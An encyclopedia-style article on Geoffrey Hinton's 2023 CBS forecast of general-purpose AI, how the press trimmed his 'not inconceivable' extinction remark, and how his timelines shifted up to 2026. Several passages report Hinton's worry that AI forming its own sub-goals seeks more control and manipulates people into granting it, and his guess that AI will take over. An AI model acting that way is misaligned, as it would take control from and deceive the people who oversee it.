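# Geoffrey Hinton's March 2023 forecast of general-purpose AI in "20 years or less"

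## What Hinton said on CBS in March 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the main developers of artificial neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. In an interview that the American television network CBS broadcast on 25 March 2023, he said that until recently he had expected "general purpose AI" to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take "20 years or less". He also said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. News outlets repeated both remarks within days, mostly without the surrounding sentences.

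A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the network learns by changing its weights until its outputs improve. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how to change each weight. Most AI researchers at the time preferred to program logic and reasoning directly, and Hinton told CBS that they thought his approach "completely ridiculous". Opinion changed after 2012, when AlexNet, a network he had built with two students, won a leading image-recognition contest. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. By March 2023 he was 75, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a part-time employee of Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow, according to Sara Brown of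 the MIT Sloan School of Management.

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted the interview. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, told CBS in the same programme that developers train these models by collecting a huge amount of text, showing the network a few words and getting it to predict the next one. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that this simple technique gives "something very useful and very powerful".

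Hinton used "general-purpose AI" for something further off and did not define it. A reasonable reading is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. His interviewer and the press mostly used the more common term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the coverage did not distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than people at nearly everything.

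### When and where

Brook Silva-Braga of *CBS Saturday Morning* interviewed Hinton on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre Hinton had co-founded. The interview date comes from CBS's description of the video, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. CBS (2023) lists the air date as 25 March on its own page. Tyler Hummel, in *The Godfather Of A.I. Opens Up*, dates the release of ChatGPT to 30 November 2022, three months before the interview.

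OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March, thirteen days after CBS recorded the interview and eleven days before it aired. GPT-4 was therefore in the news when viewers heard the forecast, but its launch cannot have influenced Hinton's estimate. In later interviews he said he had changed his mind at the beginning of 2023. If that is right, the new estimate was only a couple of months old.

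### The exchange

The relevant passage begins almost 26 minutes into the full recording. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, has a time-stamped transcript.

Silva-Braga said some people worried that AI "could take off very quickly" and catch everyone unprepared, and he asked Hinton whether that concerned him. "It does a bit," Hinton answered. He said that until quite recently he had thought "it was going to be like 20-50 years" before general-purpose AI arrived, but that he now thought it "may be 20 years or less".

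Hinton had answered about when AI might reach some threshold, but the question of a fast take-off concerns how quickly it would improve after that, for instance by redesigning itself. Some ten minutes later, Silva-Braga returned to the point and asked whether computers were close to coming up with their own ideas for improving themselves. Hinton said "yes, we might be", and that people would have to think hard about how to control that. On whether they could, he said "We don't know" and added that they could try.

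Earlier in the interview, Silva-Braga asked whether it was silly to think, as some people did, that general-purpose AI could be five years away. Hinton said he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out now", though a few years before he would have said "no way".

Silva-Braga then switched to the term AGI, saying that some people thought it could be massively dangerous because nobody knows what a system "so much smarter than us" will do. That describes superintelligence better than general-purpose AI, but Hinton did not point this out. He said he shared the concern "a bit". He thought the aim should be to make the technology "synergistic", so that it helps people, and that one of the main problems was political. He was not confident that President Putin would use AI in ways that help people, and he thought that if Putin had autonomous lethal weapons, which select and attack targets without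 a human decision, "he'd use them right away". Hinton had called for an international ban on such weapons in 2017.

Silva-Braga asked about extinction only after that. He called it the most pointed version of the question, told Hinton he was free to laugh it off or not answer, and asked for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", as a number if possible. "It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," Hinton said, and laughed. He then added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

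Hinton added that if people are sensible, they will try to develop AI so that it doesn't wipe them out. He was worried about the political system, "where it needs everybody to be sensible".

### What he committed himself to

Taken literally, Hinton's statement that general-purpose AI "may be" 20 years or less away commits him to very little, because "may be" expresses a possibility without giving its probability. Even if general-purpose AI first appears in 2060, his statement will still have been true in 2023.

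Hinton's "20 years or less" is most naturally read as a best guess that general-purpose AI will arrive by March 2043, because he contrasted it with an earlier estimate that was plainly a best guess. This reading is stronger than the literal one. The forecast was also a large revision, since 20 years had been the soonest he expected general-purpose AI and was now the latest. In his answer about five years, he left open the possibility that it would arrive by March 2028, but did not say how likely that was.

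Hinton may also have set an earliest date. He said people were right to worry already, "even though it's not going to happen in the next year or two". It is unclear what "it" refers to. *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (CBS News, 2023) placed the remark after a sentence about a handful of companies or governments gaining enormous power. Fox News took the remark to be about the most serious consequences of AI in general. If Hinton also had general-purpose AI in mind, he was forecasting it for no earlier than about 2025.

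The missing definition does more damage to the forecast than the missing probability. Journalists and press officers had to supply a target themselves, and they supplied several:

- Fox News described general-purpose AI as AI with several purposes, "including speech recognition, answering questions and translation". ChatGPT could already answer questions and translate, so on this definition there was hardly anything left to forecast.
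- Futurism wrote of AGI with "human or superhuman levels of intelligence".
- The University of Toronto's alumni office settled for human levels.
- The same university's computer science department, in *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI*, described AGI as AI that "far surpasses human levels of intelligence".

The first machine that fits the alumni office's description and the first that fits the department's could arrive years apart, so Hinton's forecast could be right under one description and wrong under the other.

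"Not inconceivable" is even weaker, since it means only that extinction is possible. Someone who put the odds at one in a million or one in two could say it. Hinton gave no time limit, and a range from naught to 100 percent excludes nothing. He said more in the sentences that followed, where he made the outcome depend on how people and governments behave. That might be one reason he was reluctant to give a number, though he didn't say so.

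### Headlines and transcript

CBS News was the first to trim Hinton's answer. Its written story of 25 March kept "not inconceivable" and "that's all I'll say", but cut the joke before them and the remarks about being sensible after them. The story also changed the question. Silva-Braga had asked about AI wiping out humanity, which could happen through an accident or misuse, but CBS News wrote of the odds of AI "trying to wipe out humanity", which suggests a machine with that goal.

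CBS News also reported a dissenting view from Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who was building large language models for a living. Frosst did not think that current technology "naturally leads to artificial general intelligence" or that "we're close to that". CBS added that Hinton had once agreed but was now more cautious. Most of the follow-up coverage left out Frosst's doubt about AGI.

Fox News made the same cuts around "not inconceivable". Its other errors tended to make Hinton sound calmer than he had been. It opened by reporting that he thought it not inconceivable that AI "poses a threat to humanity", although the phrase "wiping out humanity" appeared further down. Fox also reported that Hinton thought computers might "eventually" gain the ability to improve themselves, but he had been asked whether they were close to that and had answered that they might be. It also dated the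 interview to "this week", which would put it after the release of GPT-4.

Futurism put the words "Nonzero Chance" above its report, a fair paraphrase of "not inconceivable", but like CBS News it wrote of AI "trying" to wipe out humanity. It also quoted parts of the interview that the others had left out. Hinton had called ChatGPT a "kind of idiot savant" that "doesn't really understand about truth", because it has to reconcile the conflicting opinions in its training data, whereas a person tries to hold a consistent view of the world. His shorter estimate did not rest on a belief that ChatGPT was nearly as intelligent as a person. He expected later systems to understand different world views, and this led him back to politics: "You don't want some big for-profit company deciding what's true."

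The worst distortion was BGR's headline, *AI Pioneer Admits There Is A Small Chance AI Leads To Humanity's Extinction*, which attributed to Hinton an estimate he had declined to give. The article also reported him as saying that the threat "isn't massive", though he had said nothing about its size.

The outlets reported the forecast more accurately than the extinction remark, printing it almost word for word. The University of Toronto's version differs only slightly. In it, Hinton "used to think it might be 20 to 50 years", while in the transcript he "thought it was going to be" that long. The university's less firm wording makes his change of mind look milder than it was.

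### How people read him at the time

William, as a commenter calls him, wrote the LessWrong post after two days of seeing people share articles with the clipped quotation. He pointed out that Hinton had been talking about Putin just before the extinction question, which plausibly explains why Hinton's answer turned to politics. William thought the interview was not very strong evidence of what Hinton believed, and drew only tentative conclusions. Hinton seemed to him more concerned about bad actors misusing AI than about good actors accidentally building an AI that destroys humanity. William couldn't tell whether Hinton would put the chance of extinction above 1%, or above 10%, and thought Hinton might take the possibility quite seriously but not want a number on the record.

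The reading about misuse fits the two minutes or so that end with the extinction question better than it fits the rest of the recording. About four minutes after that question, Hinton raised the possibility that AI systems would create sub-goals of their own that conflicted with what their programmers wanted. He later admitted, in a passage the post also transcribes, that nobody knows whether people could control machines that improve themselves. Both are worries about accidents, although he put more emphasis on misuse.

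In the thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on the discussion site Scanalyst, one viewer recalled Hinton as "largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios" and as having cited Google as a company that took great care over the risks. "Dismissive" is hard to square with Hinton's answers, because he said he shared the concern, would not rule out five years, and would not call extinction inconceivable. His laugh and repeated "a bit" could have left that impression.

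The viewer wrote this only after Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May, in a post that opened with "What a difference a month makes!" and quoted *The New York Times* at length. According to the newspaper, Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He still worked for Google when he spoke to Silva-Braga, so his praise of the company should carry less weight. There is less reason to attribute his silence about the odds to discretion, because he may not have had an estimate in mind.

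## Why he shortened the estimate and left Google

Hinton explained his change of mind more fully in May 2023, in interviews and talks that began the day his departure from Google became public. His two main reasons were that language models had shown abilities he had not expected, and that he had come to think digital computers are far better than brains at sharing what they learn.

Both reasons conflicted with a belief Hinton had held for most of his career. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed "brains were better". According to Time (2023), he had also expected AI systems to improve as researchers made them more like the brain. If so, human-level AI would probably require a better understanding of the brain, which was coming slowly. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing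 AI Takeover*, that his mission had always been to find out how the brain learns and that he had "sort of failed". Once he thought digital systems might already have a better method than the brain, he had one less reason to expect a long wait.

### The joke and the compost heap

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a large language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton had long regarded this ability as a landmark because he thought any system that had it must really understand. He told Lazarus that it "shocked" him. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called it the closest he had come to a eureka moment, part of a "eureka month or two" that also included the arrival of ChatGPT.

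In that interview, Hinton also described asking GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that the time scales and energies are very different but that both are chain reactions. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Hinton explained that a network with too few connections to store every fact separately has to compress the information, storing the general idea of a chain reaction once and then how particular cases differ. To do that it must find analogies, perhaps including some that no person has noticed.

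Two anecdotes are weak evidence of understanding. Similar explanations in the training data could account for part of either answer, an objection sceptics of language models often raise. The joke matters more as evidence about Hinton's forecast, because he had picked that landmark beforehand and a machine reached it sooner than he expected. That is a good reason to shorten an estimate, but how much depends on how many landmarks are left, and he didn't list them.

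### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton put the human brain at about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots at about 1 trillion, as Fortune (2023) reported that October. Yet he told the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May, according to Brown, that these models had a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. With a hundredth of the connections, that would be 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, although Hinton did not do this calculation himself. He took the contrast as a sign that backpropagation might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

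These numbers are rough. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4. There is also no unit for general knowledge, so "a thousand times" is an impression of how many facts the models can produce. A brain also uses many of its connections for seeing and moving, which a text-only model doesn't have to do.

The comparison also leaves out how much language each has learned from. A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so its wider knowledge might come from that text rather than from a better way of learning. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount, and by that measure the brain's method still looks better. Metz (2023) reported in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton still considered the systems inferior to the brain in some ways.

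### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton came to the argument about sharing while trying to save energy. Near the end of his time at Google, he was looking for ways to run language models on analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages instead of exact digits. He told Lazarus that the brain runs on about 30 watts and that digital systems need far more power.

*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper Hinton published in December 2022, contrasted digital networks, whose weights produce the same behaviour on any suitable machine, with analog networks, which learn to exploit the quirks of their own circuits. An analog network's weights are therefore of little use in another device. Hinton called this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

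Backpropagation works poorly on mortal hardware because it needs an accurate model of what the circuits compute. The forward-forward algorithm avoids this requirement by running the network on real data and then on made-up data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the made-up data.

A mortal computer can still pass on what it knows, but only by having a younger computer imitate its outputs. Hinton compared this to education and called it "a slow and painful process" in the abstract for his Cambridge lecture of 25 May, published in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). Digital copies have a faster method:

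1. Engineers load the same weights onto many machines.
2. Each copy reads different data and works out how it would change its weights.
3. The machines average those changes and apply the result to every copy.

Suppose a connection has a strength of 2.4. Training on different data, one copy of the model would raise it to 2.5 and another would leave it alone. After averaging, both copies use 2.45, so the second has learned a little from data it wasn't trained on. Hinton gave this sharing as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person, in the abstract for a talk that autumn, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023).

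He put numbers on the difference in the 2025 podcast. A sentence contains "maybe 100 bits" of information, people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, and copies of a model can average a trillion weights. In that passage he did not say how many bits each weight takes. If it takes 16, a common format, one exchange contains

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, equivalent to 160 billion sentences at 100 bits per sentence. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 50,000 years to say them. The number of weights, the bits per sentence and the speaking rate are Hinton's figures. The 16 bits per weight is an illustrative assumption, so the totals are illustrative too. Hinton summarized the difference by saying that digital systems are "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

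This calculation measures the size of the message, not how much the recipient learns. Many of the bits describe tiny adjustments, and the adjustments from different copies often overlap. A 100-bit sentence can also convey a lot because the listener already knows so much. The advantage in useful knowledge is therefore probably much smaller than 160 billion to one, though it could still be enormous.

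Hinton also overstated how quickly copies of a model share what they learn. He told Lazarus that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly". That is roughly true of copies in training, but the companies running chatbots in 2023 generally kept the weights fixed while people used them, so a fact that came up in one conversation did not reach the other copies. His example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a rare condition, still holds, because it only requires a system to learn from more cases than one person could ever see.

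### Why the argument gives no date

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that digital systems can surpass people. It includes no estimate of how fast they are improving or how far they have to go. In both the May and the autumn abstracts, Hinton wrote that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us", without saying how soon.

The facts behind the sharing argument were not new either. Digital computers had always been able to make exact copies, and engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade. The argument would have been nearly as strong in 2013, when Hinton presumably still expected a long wait for general-purpose AI. It can explain why he stopped believing in an obstacle, but not why he settled on 20 years.

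Time magazine wrote that, at the current pace of growth, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, or before the end of 2028. But if a trillion connections can already hold more knowledge than a person has, as Hinton claimed, then reaching 100 trillion has no special significance, and the number of connections would be a poor guide to when machines match people.

That leaves his surprise at recent models as the main basis for the date. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told Metz, and then "propagate it forwards". This is an extrapolation, but he didn't say how to measure ability or what level would count as general-purpose AI, so two people could follow his advice and get answers decades apart. He was also vague when he told Lazarus that many people expected AI to become smarter than us in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". His own published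 estimate that month was 5 to 20 years.

His earlier, longer estimate may also have had little basis. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and a problem for later, and that he wished he had thought about it sooner.

In the 2025 podcast, Hinton raised a good objection to his own argument, which is that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. Sharing weights would then produce a system that knows almost everything people have written but can't go far beyond it. He considered this possible but still expected superintelligence.

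### Leaving Google

*The New York Times* first reported Hinton's departure on 1 May 2023. Cade Metz, who had interviewed him in Toronto the week before, wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced the tweet in full.

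Hinton's correction was fair, though he and Metz disagreed only slightly. Metz had reported that Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. But he also mentioned that Hinton had been reluctant to criticise companies before he quit, and some readers could have concluded that he would now criticise them.

Hinton told Lazarus that Google had held its chatbots back for a long time and released them only after OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft left it no choice. In 2025 he added a less flattering motive, that Google might have been protecting its reputation.

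Hinton's age played a larger part in his departure than most of the early coverage suggested. On 1 May he told Lazarus that his reasons were "complicated". He said that he was 75 and found technical work harder, that his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves. In later accounts he put age first. He told the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. On the 2025 podcast he said that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, which he had turned in December 2022.

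Hinton has said that he would have left Google at about that time anyway, and that he chose the date so he could speak freely in the *New York Times* story and at the EmTech Digital conference, which were two days apart. The popular picture of him resigning in protest is therefore misleading.

It is unclear when Hinton decided to leave Google. Metz wrote that Hinton had notified the company "last month", meaning April, and had spoken by phone on the Thursday before the story with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* put the notice in March, probably by mistake, since it cited the same *New York Times* interview. CNN reported that he left in the last week of April. He could have decided to leave before his CBS interview on 1 March, or weeks after it.

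### No to a pause

After OpenAI released GPT-4, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing new systems. Hinton did not sign it. This may have been partly because he was reluctant to criticise companies while he worked for one, but he also saw no realistic prospect of a pause. He told Lazarus there was no "chance whatsoever" of one, because China would carry on if the West stopped. At EmTech Digital he said that stopping might be rational but was naive to expect, because both companies and countries compete.

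Hinton objected to a pause as infeasible and didn't argue that it would be harmful. That view also affects the forecast, because someone who expects nobody to stop has no reason to add years for a deliberate slowdown.

### What had changed since CBS

On CBS, Hinton had only gone as far as calling extinction "not inconceivable". On 1 May he told Lazarus that he had always "kind of ignored" that threat but now thought there was "a significant chance" of it. He did not want to give a number. When Lazarus pressed him, he loosely paraphrased Pascal as saying that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50 per cent.

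He also talked less about Putin and more about AI taking control. He had mentioned sub-goals only briefly on CBS, but at EmTech Digital they were his "big worry". He argued that a system that can set its own sub-goals will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal, and that if it is much smarter than people, it will be good at manipulating them into giving it that control. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quoted him telling the BBC that the AI systems of the time were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be".

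Some of this change was probably in what he felt free to say. According to Time, his realisation about digital intelligence came in February 2023, before CBS recorded its interview, and Art Dog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!* notes that he already contrasted a biological and a digital route to AI in that interview. He also told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. He therefore probably already had the main argument and much of the worry on 1 March, when he still worked for Google and, by his own later account, censored himself.

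Accounts of Hinton's regret also varied with the interviewer. Metz reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, and Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, put the regret in the headline without that qualification. Lazarus, who met him minutes after the *New York Times* story appeared, quoted him saying "I don't really have regrets". Hinton reconciled the two accounts in 2025, when he told Zhao that he felt no guilt and would make the same choices again if he knew only what he had known then.

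## How his estimates moved from 2015 to 2026

Since the CBS interview, Hinton has often said when he expects AI to overtake people and how likely he thinks it is to take control or wipe them out. His estimates are hard to compare because he counts years from the day he speaks and rarely defines the level of AI he means. In calendar years, his predicted date changed a lot between 2015 and 2023 and fairly little afterwards. His risk estimates range from 1% to 20%, but they refer to different events and periods.

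Quotation marks enclose Hinton's own words, and the other entries paraphrase press reports.

| Date | What he forecast | Wording | Probability | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI, undefined | "No sooner than 2070" | None | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | "20 years or less" | None | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AGI | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | None | 2028–2043 |
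| October 2023 | Takeover | "My guess is that they will take over" | None | No limit |
| February 2024 | AI smarter than people | "maybe in the next 20 years" | 0.5 | By 2044 |
| February 2024 | AI much smarter than people | "in the next hundred years" | "probably" | By 2124 |
| December 2024 | Extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% | By 2054 |
| April 2025 | AGI or superintelligence (reports differ) | "10 years or less" | "a good chance" | By 2035 |
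| April 2025 | Takeover | "these things will take over" | 10–20% | No limit |
| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm | Within 20 years | 20% | By 2045 |
| August 2025 | AGI or superintelligence (reports differ) | "sometime between five and 20 years" | "A reasonable bet" | 2030–2045 |
| 6 October 2026 | Time left to prepare | One or two years | None | 2027–2028 |
| 13 October 2026 | Time left to prepare | "a couple of years to adapt" | None | About 2028 |
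| October 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" (paraphrase) | By 2036 |
| 21 October 2026 | AI that "will destroy us" | "I'm not a doomer" | 1% | None in the headline |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within ten years | None | By 2036 |

### Before 2023

At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070," according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom had recently polled AI researchers, and their median answer gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, two decades before Hinton's earliest date.

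He was already pessimistic about control. He told the magazine there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", and named a baby controlling its mother as the exception. He still makes both points. His alarm in 2023 therefore came more from his new timeline than from a change in his view of whether people could control a smarter machine.

The 2070 figure probably deserves little weight as a considered forecast. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes Hinton as refusing to "say anything beyond five years" because he didn't think anyone could see much further.

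His memory of his old view also varied. On CBS he recalled expecting general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Five weeks later, in the *New York Times* interview that The Decoder quoted, he recalled thinking it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He gave 30 to 50 years again to the American radio network NPR, as Musto reported for Fox News, and to CNN in 2025. His change of mind looks bigger if the old range began at 30 years instead of 20, because even its low end was then at least ten years above his new estimate.

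The longer version is closer to the 2015 remark, but thirty years from 2022 is 2052, still 18 years before the earliest date he had given Bostrom. Either he had been gradually shortening his estimate, or the numbers were only ever rough impressions. The first possibility would cast doubt on his statement, quoted in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), that he had "suddenly switched" his views. The second seems more likely, given his reluctance to look more than five years ahead.

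### Five to 20 years, then even odds

The same paper quotes the estimate Hinton published in May 2023, "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". This added a lower limit to his CBS forecast but changed little else. The upper limit was still 2043, and he had already told Silva-Braga that he wouldn't rule out five years.

In a *Guardian* interview that Technology Times reposted, Hinton gave the same five to 20 years but added that he "wouldn't rule out a year or two" or 100 years. He expressed less of this uncertainty in other interviews. He told NPR that AGI was "Maybe only five years away", which is only the near end of his range. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* quotes him as saying "Not in a hundred years and not in fifty years", which excludes the long wait he had allowed for in the *Guardian*.

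Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture, on 19 February 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024). In the lecture, he put the probability that AI would get smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5, and thought it would "probably" be much smarter than people within a hundred years.

AIM's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* wrongly reported this as a shorter estimate. Hinton's earlier range of five to 20 years suggests he thought general-purpose AI would probably arrive by 2043. In Oxford he gave even odds that AI would be smarter than people by early 2044, which is slightly more cautious. AIM also applied the 20 years to superintelligence, although Hinton had given a hundred years for AI to become much smarter than people.

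A probability with a deadline allows some arithmetic. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, provided it hasn't happened yet, and call that chance p. The chance of getting through 20 years without an arrival is then (1 − p)²⁰, which has to equal 0.5:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 3.4% a year

chance within five years = 1 − 0.5^(5/20) ≈ 16%

chance within ten years = 1 − 0.5^(10/20) ≈ 29%

On these assumptions, Hinton's Oxford estimate implies about a 16% chance that AI will become smarter than people by February 2029. The flat rate of 3.4% a year is a simplification. If progress builds on itself, as Hinton expects, the yearly chance should be lower at first and higher later, so 16% is probably too high for the first five years. In a June 2024 interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024), he again gave even odds that AI would outsmart humanity.

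### The second CBS interview

Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton again for a programme that CBS broadcast on 26 April 2025. "AI has developed even faster than I thought," Hinton told him, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land. He pointed to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

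He put the wait at 4 to 19 years, his usual range less one year. That gives 2029 to 2044, the same dates that "five to 20 years" would have given a year earlier. This part of the new estimate therefore didn't bring the dates forward, though PPC Land called the estimate "a significant acceleration".

He then said there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". If a good chance means at least 50%, the yearly chance is at least 6.7%, about double the Oxford figure. This is the best candidate for a real revision of his arrival date since 2023, and he explained it by saying that AI had beaten his expectations. Whether it is one depends on what he meant by "a good chance", since the Oxford figure already implied 29% within ten years and some people would call that a good chance too.

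It is also unclear what kind of AI Hinton was forecasting. PPC Land wrote that he meant superintelligence, but Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, took him to mean AGI. If PPC Land was right, the revision was large, because 14 months earlier he had allowed a hundred years for AI much smarter than people.

By August 2025 he was back to the old range. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, a moderator asked how close AI was to vastly outsmarting humans. According to Worth, Hinton said most experts expected it in five to 20 years and added, "It could be just a few years." CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) quoted him as calling five to 20 years "a reasonable bet" for AGI, rather than for AI that vastly outsmarts humans. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* correctly described this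 as much sooner than his earlier estimates of 30 to 50 years, but he had given up those estimates more than two years before.

In 2023, Hinton gave a range of five to 20 years, which meant between 2028 and 2043. He gave the same range in 2025, which moved the forecast two years later, to between 2030 and 2045.

Hinton reached his estimate by extrapolating progress towards a threshold. Two years of progress should bring that threshold two years closer, and faster progress than he expected should bring it closer still. "Five to 20 years" in August 2025 is therefore hard to reconcile with "even faster than I thought" in April, unless the range was a stock answer. Repeating the same range would be reasonable if the chance of arrival were the same every year, because the expected wait would never get shorter.

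He has also erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 2016 he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In a July 2025 interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he admitted that he had been off by a factor of three. That forecast concerned a single profession and had a far clearer target than general-purpose AI.

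### Time to prepare

Hinton sounded more urgent in 2026, but often about something other than when general-purpose AI would arrive. He still discussed timing at the Sana AI Summit in New York around the end of May. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, summarised his view as "much smarter than us, and soon". TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in his lifetime. Hinton was 78, and men of that age live about another ten years on average.

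Puresource News, in a less reliable summary of the same talk, reported that he expected AI to pass the best mathematicians within a decade and reach Einstein's level within 20 years. Both forecasts could be consistent with "in his lifetime", since matching Einstein is much harder than matching an ordinary person.

In September Hinton co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and scientists at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. From then on, Hinton often talked about how long people had left to prepare.

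On 6 October he told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that regulators and safety testers might have only one or two years to catch up. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said this would be the case if models kept improving quickly and AI started helping to develop its successors. In his own research, he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed an experiment, ran the code and gave him results within minutes, a cycle that used to take about a week. He still had to choose the problem and interpret the results.

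A week later Hinton told *The Guardian* that people had "a couple of years to adapt". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same interview but focuses mainly on Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Both figures describe how soon governments need to act, not when AI will arrive. Laws and safety tests take years to set up, so Hinton could consistently think that governments have to start almost at once and that AI will not overtake people until the mid-2030s.

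Reporters mixed up these questions most in November. That month, Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described their speeches as "a three-year alarm bell" on AI outsmarting human control. Christiano also gave a figure of 18 months, and Hinton called that figure terrifying around the time of an informal summit of EU leaders in Dublin. Hinton himself estimated then that AI might overtake people within ten years.

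Counted from mid-November 2026, 18 months ends in May 2028, three years in November 2029 and ten years in November 2036. Hinton clearly took Christiano's number seriously and found it terrifying, but that doesn't mean he adopted it. His own estimate, "perhaps within ten years", is no shorter than the one he gave CBS in April 2025. It ends a year and a half later, and "perhaps" is weaker than "a good chance", the phrase he used then.

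The Danish headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) turned the warning into a prediction that AI will kill us in three years. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) kept the condition that people fail to control AI. A week after the summit, Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, to expect a different kind of event, a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He said it would be terrible, but humanity would survive it, and it wouldn't require AI smarter than people.

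### Takeover and extinction

Hinton gave no probability in his gloomiest statement about AI takeover. "My guess is that they will take over," he told an audience in Toronto on 27 October 2023, and he called humanity "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* also quotes him as saying this was his best guess and he hoped he was wrong. Calling an outcome a best guess normally means the speaker thinks it more likely than not.

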